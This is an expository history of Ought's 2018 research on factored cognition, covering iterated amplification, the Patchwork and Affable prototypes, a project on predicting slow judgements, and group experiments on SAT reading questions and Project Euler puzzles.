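# Ought's factored cognition research in 2018

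## The question Ought set out to test and its link to iterated amplification

Factored cognition is the question of whether and how people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful tasks that each require little context. Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, made this question its main project in 2018. The question came from iterated amplification, a method that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed for training AI systems on questions too hard for any one person to judge. The method depends on people being able to break such questions into parts.

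Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, opens with a thought experiment about the questions you can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. You can't learn a new branch of physics, so you probably can't answer a question about field theories with spontaneously broken supersymmetry. In the next part of the thought experiment, you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are, and each has 15 minutes of subjective time, but they run so fast that you see every reply immediately. Ought called this a one-step amplification. In the next step, each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on.

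One step adds 25 hours of thought to your 15 minutes, and a second step brings the total to about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work. But no copy ever has more than 15 minutes, so none can study physics for a month. Ought wanted to know whether thousands of hours of thought, split into 15-minute pieces, can do what a month of study does.

Stuhlmüller came from Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Ought (2018) reported in July that the contractors Ozzie Gooen, Andrew Schreiber and Ben Weinstein-Raun had written the first prototype software. Ben Rachbach ran operations on an interim basis. Zak Miller and Ben Goldhaber worked on the experiments later in the year, and Derek Elkins joined as research engineer in November. Christiano and Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, sat on the board.

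Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from AI, granted Ought $525,000 in May 2018. It gave four reasons in *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018): research on deliberation and amplification was important and neglected; the plan was flexible and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to change it when problems came up; there were some minor signs that Ought was well run; and Christiano, whose judgement Open Philanthropy trusted, was excited by the work. Christiano's enthusiasm is weak outside confirmation because he had devised the scheme, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, sat on Ought's board and made a separate grant to Ought himself.

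The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that was distributing money from Elon Musk, gave a further $225,000. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists Evans as the primary investigator, and Ought described the money as a two-year grant for factored cognition. According to the project abstract, on the page for the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* (2018), it was not yet possible to get direct evidence on whether the AI training scheme could yield capable systems that serve human interests. The applicants therefore proposed to get indirect evidence by "running amplification with humans as stand-ins for AI".

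### Amplification, HCH and distillation

Amplification means making a question-answerer more capable by letting it ask copies of itself sub-questions. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which mostly reviews Christiano's ideas, represents this as a procedure f(x, n) that solves a task x with at most n calls to H, a person with 15 minutes for a short task. The simplest procedure, f(x, n) = H(x), asks the person once and returns the reply. In the recursive version, f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n), H can call on further instances of H, who can call on others, until the n calls run out.

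Removing the limit on n gives HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult unlimited copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. HCH is an idealisation that nobody can run, but it is useful for asking what delegated human thinking could achieve with unlimited resources.

Repeated amplification becomes impractical because it requires too many people. If each person consults two others, n steps of amplification require on the order of 2^n people. Christiano's solution is distillation, training a fast model to reproduce the answers of the slower, amplified system. Iterated amplification alternates amplification and distillation, and in Stuhlmüller's simplified account it runs as follows.

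1. A person answers questions with the help of two copies, so that three people work on each question.
2. A model learns to give the answers that the group of three gives.
3. The person now consults two instances of the model in place of the two copies. The group still has three members, but each adviser answers about as well as the whole earlier group.
4. A new model learns from the new group's answers, and the cycle repeats.

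If each round of training is faithful, n rounds approximate a computation that would have needed a tree of size 2^n. That condition is far from certain to hold. Stuhlmüller said in May 2018 that rich domains would need much better machine learning than then existed, and that some domains would almost certainly resist distillation however good machine learning became.

The second condition is that the person in each round can find useful sub-questions and combine the replies. If people cannot do this for some class of hard questions, the group will answer those questions no better than one of its own advisers. The next model will then have nothing new to learn from the group, and progress on those questions will stop, even with better machine learning. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) therefore gives as its key assumption that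 a human can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy.

They think the assumption is likely to hold, partly because the bar is low. Ten agents who together do 10% better than one would be a poor return in an office, but they would still supply a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, without office politics. Human organisations outperform individuals even without these advantages. The comparison is fair up to a point, but employees bring months or years of background to each task, while the people in Ought's scheme were to have minutes. A 10% gain in one round also does not guarantee a gain in the next, when the questions are harder.

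### Supervising results and supervising reasoning

In talks in the spring of 2018, Stuhlmüller argued for the approach on grounds of alignment as well as capability. Most researchers explicitly working towards general AI at that time trained agents to succeed at tasks, often in simulated worlds, and scored the outcome. How the agents learned to make decisions stayed implicit. Stuhlmüller saw this as a problem because alignment concerns what a system is "trying to do". Scores measure that only indirectly, since two systems may reach the same score in very different ways.

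The alternative is to supervise the reasoning. People write out their thinking in small explicit steps, a record shows what information each person had at each step, and a model learns to take the steps that people would endorse. Any bad outcome would then have to result from a series of steps that people had approved. Stuhlmüller said this was a better starting point but far from a guarantee, and he expected practical systems to mix both kinds of supervision. Ought had already given a reason for caution in the taxonomy, which raised the worry that a large tree of questions might go wrong even if nobody in it makes a visible mistake, because nobody sees the whole tree.

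Imitation also limits capability, since a model that perfectly copies single human steps is only as good as a human at those steps. Decomposition is supposed to raise this limit by combining a great many steps, so both the safety argument and the capability argument depend on it.

The talk divided the problem into making deliberation explicit, which corresponds roughly to amplification, and automating it, which corresponds roughly to distillation. Ought worked almost entirely on the first. Its one attempt at automation was a project with Evans and others to predict people's slow, considered judgements from their quick ones. Ought reported that the project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time and produced relatively little scientific gain, and it put off further work until factored cognition could supply the data.

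### The October 2018 paper

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei studied the training half. They wanted to know whether the loop of amplification and distillation would work at all, because the model has to learn from a target that shifts as it improves, without an external signal of which answers are correct. They chose five toy problems with exact answers: applying a permutation many times, evaluating a chain of variable definitions, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path in a network, and finding which tree in a forest contains a given point.

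The permutation task shows how the pieces fit. A permutation σ is a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles. The decomposition rests on two identities:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To find where x goes after five shuffles, the questioner asks where x goes after two shuffles and gets y, asks where y goes after two more and gets z, then looks up where a single shuffle sends z. The questioner never needs to see the whole permutation.

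A hard-coded algorithm, rather than a person, supplied these decompositions in the role of the human expert H. It received correct answers to its questions about basic facts, such as the result of a single shuffle. Four processes ran in parallel. The algorithm answered sampled questions with help from the model X, and the system stored the transcripts. A second model, H′, learned from the transcripts to predict the algorithm's sub-questions and final answers. H′ then replaced the algorithm and worked with X to produce question-and-answer pairs in bulk. X learned from those pairs. At first X answered at random, so it could learn only what H managed alone. Once X had learned the easy answers, the combined system could answer slightly harder questions.

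Christiano and colleagues found that X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The algorithm had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples. If that ratio held in general, it would matter a great deal, because human experts could conceivably provide thousands of demonstrations but not tens of millions. However, Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions than their toy problems did.

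The experiments are solid evidence about the training loop, but they don't test factored cognition, because the experimenters knew a correct decomposition of every task before they began. They said that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and they left open whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. Ought's project studied the decomposition they had assumed, using people in place of the algorithm and questions with no known method for breaking them down.

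### Two open questions and a set of challenge problems

Stuhlmüller asked his audiences two questions about decomposition. The first was whether factored cognition can match a single person working over time on essentially all important tasks. The second was whether, if it can, sufficiently large trees of small contributions will beat every other systematic way of solving problems, or whether their ability will level off at some point.

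Experiments with people mainly test whether the method can match one person, because large trees take too long to work through by hand. Two full steps of the thought experiment would take some 2,500 hours for one question, while all of Ought's experiments in the second half of 2018 took about 100 participant-hours. Even a clear success at matching one person would therefore not have shown how far the method scales.

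To make the test a hard one, Stuhlmüller proposed problems on which decomposition seemed likely to struggle.

- **Mathematics and programming puzzles.** People sometimes give up on a puzzle, sleep, and find the solution in the shower the next day. Can a group solve it if nobody spends more than 15 minutes?
- **Textbook exercises.** A reader halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up concepts and intuitions from the earlier problems. A newcomer with 15 minutes has none, so the group must write down in explicit form what the reader absorbed. Stuhlmüller admitted that it was not entirely clear how to do this.
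- **Fact-checking.** Someone who judges whether a politician's statement is true adjusts an inner picture bit by bit, using rules of thumb that are hard to put into words. The group would have to combine all its evidence in the open.
- **Personal advice.** A question such as where to go on holiday calls for a conversation, in which each reply changes the situation.
- **Prioritising a user's tasks.** Deciding what to work on next is also a problem that the group faces about its own work, so the same reasoning might serve at both levels.

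Textbook exercises address the doubt behind the thought experiment most directly, because they require learning. Ought's 2018 experiments used reading-comprehension questions and programming puzzles, so Ought tried only one of the five kinds that year, the puzzles.

### What changed between the talk and the end of the year

Most of Ought's statements of purpose came before it had any data from groups. The taxonomy appeared in March. Stuhlmüller gave versions of the talk at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley on 25 April, at a joint seminar of DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 24 May, and at the institute itself on 25 May. In mid-July Ought still had only informal trials with a single user to report. The paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei came out in October, as did a long interview in which Christiano discussed Ought with 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers-advice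 organisation. The talk appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, on 5 December. In the year-end update that followed, Ought called its group experiments exploratory, meant to improve methods rather than to give substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

Stuhlmüller later commented on the forum post, listing changes he would make. Above all, he wanted to be more precise about the term "factored cognition", which refers to a research question and not, by itself, to a method of aligning AI. A favourable answer would still need to be combined with a training scheme such as iterated amplification. It would also be useful outside AI, for instance in tools for delegating work to other people.

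He also conceded "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which broke down particular problems, such as estimating a number roughly from upper and lower bounds. To go far beyond what the human participants know, people would have to specify general procedures for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seems harder to get right. The concession is substantial because the easy examples had made the idea look natural. He would also now describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, rather than imitation, which was simpler to explain but probably not competitive.

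The last correction is about supervising reasoning, where he thought the talk had conflated three ideas. The first is training a model to take individual steps that an expert would approve. The second is distillation proper, in which the model learns only the answers of the whole tree and could not learn the steps because there are exponentially many. The third is transparency, which means inspecting the trained model's internals to check that it behaves as the tree would.

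A reader of the forum post questioned the need for decomposition if the model learns only from top-level questions and answers. A few experts reasoning in the ordinary way, with all the context they want, could write those answers at much lower cost. The plan also looked circular to this reader, because the reason for writing out small steps was to avoid training on bare questions and answers, and distillation goes back to doing that. The reader was right about the training data. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the model's eventual procedure will generally not mirror it.

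The objection holds for questions that a few experts can answer well, where the tree is wasted effort. Iterated amplification is meant for other questions. Christiano gave the main part of a reply in 2019, when he explained why he thought Ought's work mattered. Training pushes a model towards whatever someone can measure, so when a model has learned things its judges don't know, it is hard to find an objective that rewards it for reporting them. A panel of experts will eventually fall behind the model because the panel's ability is fixed, but the amplified group need not, because its advisers improve with every round. On this view, the tree is worth the effort because it produces answers, or verdicts on answers, that no panel could give.

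In the same reply, Christiano explained why Ought asked people to split up questions that any of them could have answered whole. He was writing about Ought's later experiments, in which judges could read only a few hundred characters of a long article. He called this limit artificial and described it as a warm-up for cases where experts know things they cannot explain to one judge in a reasonable time.

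The reply gives less support to the safety argument. The approved steps are taken by the group that produces the training data, and the model that learns from the data may reach the same answers in some other way. Assurance about the model then has to come from transparency, which was not part of Ought's programme in 2018. In *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano also called amplification, which was meant to supply better answers, less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

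## What theory and prototype software showed

Before a group of people could try to answer a question in pieces, Ought had to specify what each person would see, how work would pass between them, and which steps a computer could take over. It did this first in its taxonomy and then in two command-line programs.

### From one person to a tree of workspaces

The taxonomy's simplest procedure, f(x, n) = H(x), solves only what one person can solve in 15 minutes. The next idea is a chain of calls. Each person receives the problem, the number of calls left and whatever the previous person wrote. With three calls, Ought writes this as:

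f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The person in the innermost call goes first, starting from a blank draft ("init") and knowing that two more people will follow. The person in the outermost call goes last and must deliver the answer. A chain can include any total amount of thinking and revising, but each person has to fit what they have understood into notes that the next person can read with time left to add something.

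Recursion turns the chain into a tree. Each participant has a workspace, a page that shows a question, any sub-questions already asked with their answers, and room for a reply. Every sub-question opens a new workspace for someone else. In Ought's example, the question is 351 × 5019. The first person asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. One more 5019 remains, so the last sub-question is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019. The first person then replies with the answer, 1,761,669. The person who multiplied 5019 by 300 did not need to know about 351 and could have split that task further.

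Even this small example raises the question of whether the first person's clock should keep running while others work. If it does, the whole tree has to finish within that person's 15 minutes. If it stops, the person gets extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the limit. Ought preferred to stop the clock and also change the person. One worker takes the workspace as far as the first sub-question, and when the answer arrives, another continues with only what the first one wrote down.

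Ought also needed to stop the tree from growing indefinitely, so it gave each workspace a budget, the amount of work it could use. The participant decided how much of the budget to pass to each sub-question, and when an answer came back, the system deducted only what the sub-question had used. Budgets mattered to the theory because Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work would be enough. HCH has no limit on consultation, so it doesn't by itself show how a finite tree would behave.

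### Pointers, reflection and meta-reasoning

In the scheme so far, people can pass on only what fits into a question or an answer. They could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could receive the list. Pointers, short labels that stand for larger pieces of data, remove this restriction. Someone who asks for 300 × 5019 can put each number in square brackets, and the next person then sees only "What is #1 * #2?". That person can open either pointer or, without opening #1, ask somebody else whether it equals 1.

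In Ought's larger example, a participant is asked to summarise a book and receives the book as pointer #1. Opening #1 reveals one sentence, "Who is John Galt?", and a pointer #2 to the rest. Opening #2 reveals the next sentence and a pointer #3. The participant can read a few sentences and hand the remainder to others, so the group can work on the whole book although no member reads more than a small part of it. Pointers let participants pass the book around, but somebody still has to decide which passages matter to the summary without having read the others.

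Nobody can change the data behind a pointer once it exists. Ought chose this rule so that each participant's job would simply be to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. If participants could change shared data, they might affect distant parts of the tree in ways that person would never see.

Reflection is a command that gives a participant a pointer to the record of the whole tree. The participant can then ask others about it, such as which operations used up the budget or whether any part of the work explicitly searched through more than a million possibilities. Ought included reflection as a remedy for failures that occur even though nobody makes a visible mistake. It also recognized that the record of a large computation is too large for one person, so participants would have to study it in pieces. A group that cannot solve hard problems in pieces may also be unable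 to diagnose its own failures that way.

Meta-reasoning means asking the system how to approach a question before answering it. A participant first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receives an approach as pointer #2, and then asks for the result of applying #2 to #1. A larger budget for the first question may change the approach completely, and participants can also ask how best to look for approaches. In a talk published by Ought (2018), Stuhlmüller called meta-reasoning in some ways the most important of his examples, because very good solutions would require more than participants' first ideas for splitting a problem. The example was far from complete, and Stuhlmüller later commented that the tree behind one illustration contained little beyond what the screenshot showed and that fuller versions were still planned.

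### Running a program and finding one

Recursion and pointers together are enough to run any algorithm. Participants can do this by simulating a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can imitate every other computer by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Each participant carries out one step by reading the symbol at the current place, looking up the rule, writing a symbol and moving left or right. The tape is a chain of pointers that runs in both directions, so nobody needs to see more than one place on it. Participants can also act out an interpreter for a programming language, which can run any program in that language.

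This result shows only that limiting people to short contributions does not, in principle, rule out any computation. One clerk with a rule book and enough paper can also run any algorithm, and the argument would hold even if the participants understood nothing about the question they were helping to answer. It also assumes that somebody already has the right program. Stuhlmüller acknowledged this limit, saying that if a group fails at some problem, the reason is that it cannot "come up with the program by composing short-term tasks".

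The textbook exercise among Stuhlmüller's challenge problems shows the difficulty. A group of newcomers could run a program that replaced an experienced reader's concepts and intuitions, but nobody, including the experienced reader, can spell out that program. His tentative first step was to have participants translate the relevant parts of the book into explicit representations of meaning, built from nested pointers. Later participants could then ask whether a proposition with one meaning implies a proposition with another.

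Stuhlmüller acknowledged that this resembles "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the older tradition of building intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. The main advantage he saw over that tradition was that his procedures could be extremely wasteful, since a trained model would eventually approximate them and nobody would carry them out in full. For example, participants might need to tell whether two sentences contradict each other in a language none of them know. They might specify a procedure that computes the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases, which no group could finish by hand. The procedure would still have to be correct, however, and Stuhlmüller said that getting this breakdown right would be substantially harder than judging the sentences directly.

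### Reusing what people have already done

Much of the work in a large tree is repetitive, and a computer can take over exact repetitions without any machine learning. Cache-based automation records each action a person takes, along with everything the person could see, and reuses the action whenever the same context recurs.

Pointers let a participant's recorded actions apply to many inputs. Ought's example is the question "What is the length of list #1?". The participant asks whether #1 is empty and learns that it is not. They then ask for the rest of the list after the first item, which is returned as #2, and for the length of #2, which is returned as #3. Finally, they ask for 1 + #3 and give the result as the reply. In a second workspace, the list is empty and the reply is 0. Together, the two workspaces give the complete outline of an algorithm for finding the length of any list, because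 the participant never opened #1 and the recorded actions therefore apply to any list it could stand for. The smaller questions about remainders and addition need recorded routines of their own, but people have to supply those only once too.

Ought considered pushing this further with meta-execution, in which participants see the question "What action should we take in context #1?" instead of the task itself. The words of the context, and even the letters of each word, are hidden behind further pointers. If participants choose an action without opening every pointer, that action applies to many contexts. But each step of the original work becomes a tree of its own.

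Caching assumes that a person always takes the same action in the same context. Stuhlmüller called a related simplification, that all participants are essentially identical, "obviously false". The caching assumption does little harm when a context has one correct action, as in finding the length of a list. When the context calls for a judgement, the system saves the first person's decision, including any mistake, and reuses it whenever the same context comes up.

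Ben Weinstein-Raun implemented these ideas in the spring of 2018 in Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program written in Python. A user can take four actions: ask a sub-question, write on a scratchpad, unlock a pointer to see what it holds, or reply. Users can refer to an answer before it exists, so someone can ask three questions in a row, each using the previous answer, and wait only when unlocking the last one. A demonstration shows the program automatically working through the question of whether a list is sorted.

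Building Patchwork exposed problems that were easy to miss in theory. The program had no budgets, so automated steps could in principle trigger each other forever, and it needed a special check to prevent this. Adding budgets would have made the cache less effective, because participants see their budget, and the same question with 90 units left and with 91 would count as two different contexts. Ought listed possible fixes, such as showing budgets only to the nearest power of ten or hiding them behind pointers. Failed answers were another problem, because the text of a failure could end up inside the next question, as in "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?". According to the documentation, the program's basic concepts are probably not powerful enough for a complete HCH system.

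Derek Elkins wrote the successor, Affable, in Haskell. It works as an interpreter for a simple programming language. People supply the code by answering questions, one piece at a time, as the program needs it. Users can export the recorded actions as fairly readable Haskell code.

Elkins used Affable to check that a finite number of human actions can automate arbitrary computation. The test case was the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function and which can nevertheless express any computation. In its notation, λx.x is the function that returns its input unchanged. Through questions and answers, Elkins built a CEK machine, a standard design for evaluating such expressions. It keeps track of the expression in hand, the current values of the variables, and the work still to do afterwards. Elkins then asked what two short expressions evaluate to:

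(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

The first question applies the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, to a copy of itself. The second uses a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. Ought reported that answering these two questions by hand was enough to automate the evaluation of every later expression, including exponentiation with numbers encoded as functions and computations that never end. Elkins read the recorded behaviour as code and confirmed that it was correct.

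Two examples can be enough because an evaluator only has to apply functions, set functions aside as finished values, and look up variables. The second expression adds the only complication missing from the first, which is having to look past the more recent variable y to find the value of x. Once people have shown the system each kind of step, longer expressions only repeat those steps.

This is a working demonstration of the universality argument, and it goes beyond the argument by showing how little human effort a known algorithm can require. But Elkins knew the algorithm beforehand, every step had one correct action, and the relevant contexts recurred exactly. None of this holds when someone weighs evidence about a politician's claim. The wording varies, the details matter, and a participant who opens a pointer to read them creates a context that may never recur.

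### Why caching is not enough

If every workspace asks two sub-questions, a tree with n levels below the top question has 2^(n+1) − 1 workspaces, or 2,097,151 when n = 20. If each workspace requires one action, automating 90% of the actions still leaves about 210,000 for people to do. At one minute each, these would take about 3,500 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for a single question.

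Because each extra level doubles the tree, a tenfold reduction in work allows only a little more than three extra levels, and automating 99% of the work would allow fewer than seven. Stuhlmüller concluded that a computer must take over entire subtrees, and must learn to do so from an amount of data that does not grow exponentially. Affable could do this for the lambda calculus because nothing in its subtrees was new. For questions that keep introducing something new, Ought proposed distillation, in which a model learns to give a subtree's answer directly.

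A program could predict what a person would do in a context slightly different from any on record, which is more than exact reuse but less than full distillation. It would need a way to determine when not to guess. A year before the taxonomy, Stuhlmüller (2017) had explained in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* why this is difficult. A system that responds only to exact matches will almost never respond, while one that responds more freely usually has no way to determine whether its response is appropriate. He set the problem aside in that paper, and Ought took it up in its project with Evans.

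### Predicting slow judgements

Judging carefully whether a news story is true might take hours of research, so the thousands of careful judgements that machine learning needs are hard to collect, while quick guesses are much easier to collect. The idea was to train a model on many quick guesses and a few careful judgements, and have it predict the careful ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes this as similar to the earliest rounds of distillation, when the amplified system is still weak.

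Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected the data for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* with a web app called ThinkAgain. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, and could revise it as they got more time. Some statements called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. For these, participants could not look anything up, and had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more for a second and 180 more for a third. Other statements came from American politics and had been rated by the fact-checking site Politifact. For these, participants could search the web and had periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The app gathered 18,577 judgements on estimation statements from 619 people and 7,974 on political statements from 594 people.

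The team tried several standard methods. Most were forms of collaborative filtering, a technique used for film recommendations, which predicts one person's response from the responses of similar people. Another was a regression that pooled everyone's judgements of the same question and ignored who made them. The team also trained each method with about 97% of the considered judgements removed, to imitate a situation where they are scarce. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

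| Method | Estimates, all data | Estimates, 3% of slow judgements | Politics, all data | Politics, 3% of slow judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

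With all the data, the pooled regression had about 29% less error than constant 50% guessing on estimates and 10% less on political statements. Removing nearly all the slow judgements made it only modestly worse. This is weak evidence that quick guesses can largely replace slow judgements, because the two differed less in this dataset than the team had hoped, which made a good substitute easy to find. Evans had defined slow judgements in *Predicting Slow Judgment* as ones that take a long time because of things like serial reasoning, experiments or discussions with experts, but ThinkAgain's participants had at most eight minutes.

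Evans and colleagues reported two further flaws. Most people had answered only a handful of questions (the median was five), so real differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and collaborative filtering had little data to work with. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for a model to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The second flaw bears most directly on Ought's purpose. The pooled regression ignored a question's wording and relied on other people's responses to it, so, like a cache, it could not help with a question that nobody had yet answered.

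Two team members, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, tried to predict the slow judgements by hand from the same training data. They found the task very hard and did about as well as a simple model, which Ought took as some evidence that the data held no obvious patterns for better algorithms to find. The technical report concludes that the dataset is unlikely to be a good testing ground. It recommends choosing tasks that reward longer research, collecting more answers per person, and using far more questions, most of them with quick judgements only.

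Ought thought the results did not justify Stuhlmüller's 400 hours of work. It still considered the problem important, but doubted that lessons from estimates and political claims would apply to actions in workspaces. It planned to review future collaborations monthly and decide each time whether to continue, change course or stop.

In July 2018 Ought still planned to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation. By the end of the year it had gone ahead with group experiments, using apps that did not support automation, so people had to take every step themselves.

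## What the experiments with people found

Ought's informal trials up to July 2018 used Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and answers, and had one person fill in every workspace. That person remembered the top-level question and all earlier answers, even while working on a sub-question that should make sense without them. Ought wrote that month that it should already have run basic trials with several people, because these would take little effort and give evidence of how much harder decomposition becomes when participants are truly isolated from one another. It planned to run these trials with about five people within two months, perhaps with a manager assigning tasks.

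In the second half of 2018, Ought split its participant-hours evenly between Mosaic and Relay, a simpler app in which people took turns working in one shared workspace.

### Mosaic and the reading questions

Assigning tasks by hand was harder than Ought had expected, so Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace, spread the work evenly across the top-level questions, and made sure sub-questions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

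Ought then ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI alignment) and similar organisations. In all but one session, the group worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which ask about a passage of several hundred words. All but the last session had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace, which is a tenth of the time each copy has in Ought's original thought experiment. The sessions took about 50 participant-hours in total, including time spent discussing strategy and giving feedback.

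In the second session, the group had five SAT questions, each of which grew into a separate tree. Participants saw one workspace at a time and met in a chat to discuss strategy and problems. Their isolation was far from complete. Someone who took 90-second turns for an hour without a break would have taken 40 turns, or eight per tree if they moved evenly among the five. By the later visits they would probably have known a good deal about the passage. A much larger pool of people would reduce this problem. One rough outside estimate was that a system able to answer a question within about three hours would need 600 to 36,000 users.

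The group finished only a few of the questions it attempted. Ought reported that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes take at least one to two hours when split into pieces, or roughly 6 to 24 times as long. Sessions lasted only an hour, so most trees ran out of time. Ought thought the group could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, but both this forecast and the ratio are based largely on unfinished trees. Ought also did not specify whether it meant elapsed time or the group's combined working time. If it meant elapsed time, and more than one person worked on each question, the total labour was even greater.

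Some of this overhead is hard to avoid. A person working alone reads the passage once and then looks back at it, while every participant in a tree has to work out what the question refers to, open the relevant pointers, and write an answer that makes sense to someone who may not have opened them.

Ought responded by adding oracles, participants with full background and no budget limit. Oracles directly answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. If a group could obviously find a date in the passage, an oracle supplies the date and the others work on something harder. This lets a group attempt larger questions in an hour, but any success depends on the untested assumption that isolated participants could have handled the oracle's share. An oracle who knows the whole passage may also give a more useful answer than isolated participants would have.

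### From time limits to character limits

Ought found that 90-second turns forced people to divide the work, but also caused "frantic action" that may have made the problem harder than necessary. By December it was more optimistic about limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters per workspace. Miller had built such limits into Mosaic.

Time limits and character limits restrict different things. In 90 seconds, a fast reader may get through most of a passage, while a slow typist may fail to write down an answer they already know. When a tree fails, the cause could be the decomposition or the time limit. With a limit of 400 characters, about 70 words, even a fast reader can't read the whole passage, and everyone has time to think. This is closer to what Ought wanted to test, but a character limit doesn't limit effort. Someone who spends an hour on 70 words is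 no longer doing a small piece of work, and the training scheme needs pieces that people can supply in quantity.

Participants also needed shared norms. For example, they had not settled whether to use the whole budget for a question or return whatever they could not use well. Without a norm, the asker cannot tell whether a quick reply means the question was easy or someone gave up. Participants collected proposed norms in a shared document, but by December they did not consistently agree on them or follow them. This problem hardly arises in theory, because copies of one person would all make the same choice. Real people need practice to act with anything like that uniformity, and Ought concluded that it wanted a mostly stable group that could build up skill.

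Stuhlmüller was hesitant to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, but in Ought's year-end update he said the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and more time per question. He also thought the sessions had probably not reached the central difficulty of the problem. His verdict is difficult to check because it depends on what he expected, and Ought published no forecast with the results.

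Stuhlmüller later explained that the experiments were meant to produce good feedback on the set-up and that the design changed a lot from week to week, so the seven sessions did not repeat the same test. He had kept the groups small and chosen people who knew the research because it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question of interest. That was a sensible way to improve the software, but it limits how far the results apply to other people. Volunteers who understand why a sub-question should stand on its own are likely to write better sub-questions than newcomers.

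### Relay and the programming puzzles

The idea for Relay came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the October paper. Ben Goldhaber built the app and ran the experiments from September to November 2018. Mosaic was based on the assumption that a tree was the right structure. Ought used Relay to see what strategies people would find if nobody imposed one.

The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematical insight and working code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The player had 10 minutes to make notes in a Google document and write code in a browser-based editor. Then the next player took over the notes and code. The chain ended when somebody found the answer the website accepts.

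Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours, and solved four. Many of the problems received little work, which may partly explain the low success rate. The organisers expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the average problem got seven attempts, or 70 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 got fewer than five attempts, so at most 40 minutes. One person working for the same time might well have failed to solve some of these too.

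Results varied widely between chains. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and had the answer after three turns. On another, 13 attempts ended with an answer that was off by one hundred-millionth, which still counted as a failure.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a program to count the numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program recorded which digits had already appeared, but one faulty line failed to mark the first digit as seen, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, which was too little time to understand the program and find the mistake, so they had to rely on code they could not properly check.

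Ought picked out three habits that seemed to help:

- Players spent part of their turn preparing for the next player, for instance by organising the notes and restating the problem in simpler terms.
- They wrote tests to check the solutions to parts of the problem.
- They kept a list of tasks and marked which ones were good next steps and which ones somebody still had to make more concrete.

One player later recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The player could do that in ten minutes without understanding the full puzzle. At other times, the player found ten pages of notes with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn reading. The prime-number test was the kind of task Ought was looking for, but it is also a standard piece of programming that people already know how to separate from the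 rest of a problem. Ought did not think it had learned much about which strategies were most promising.

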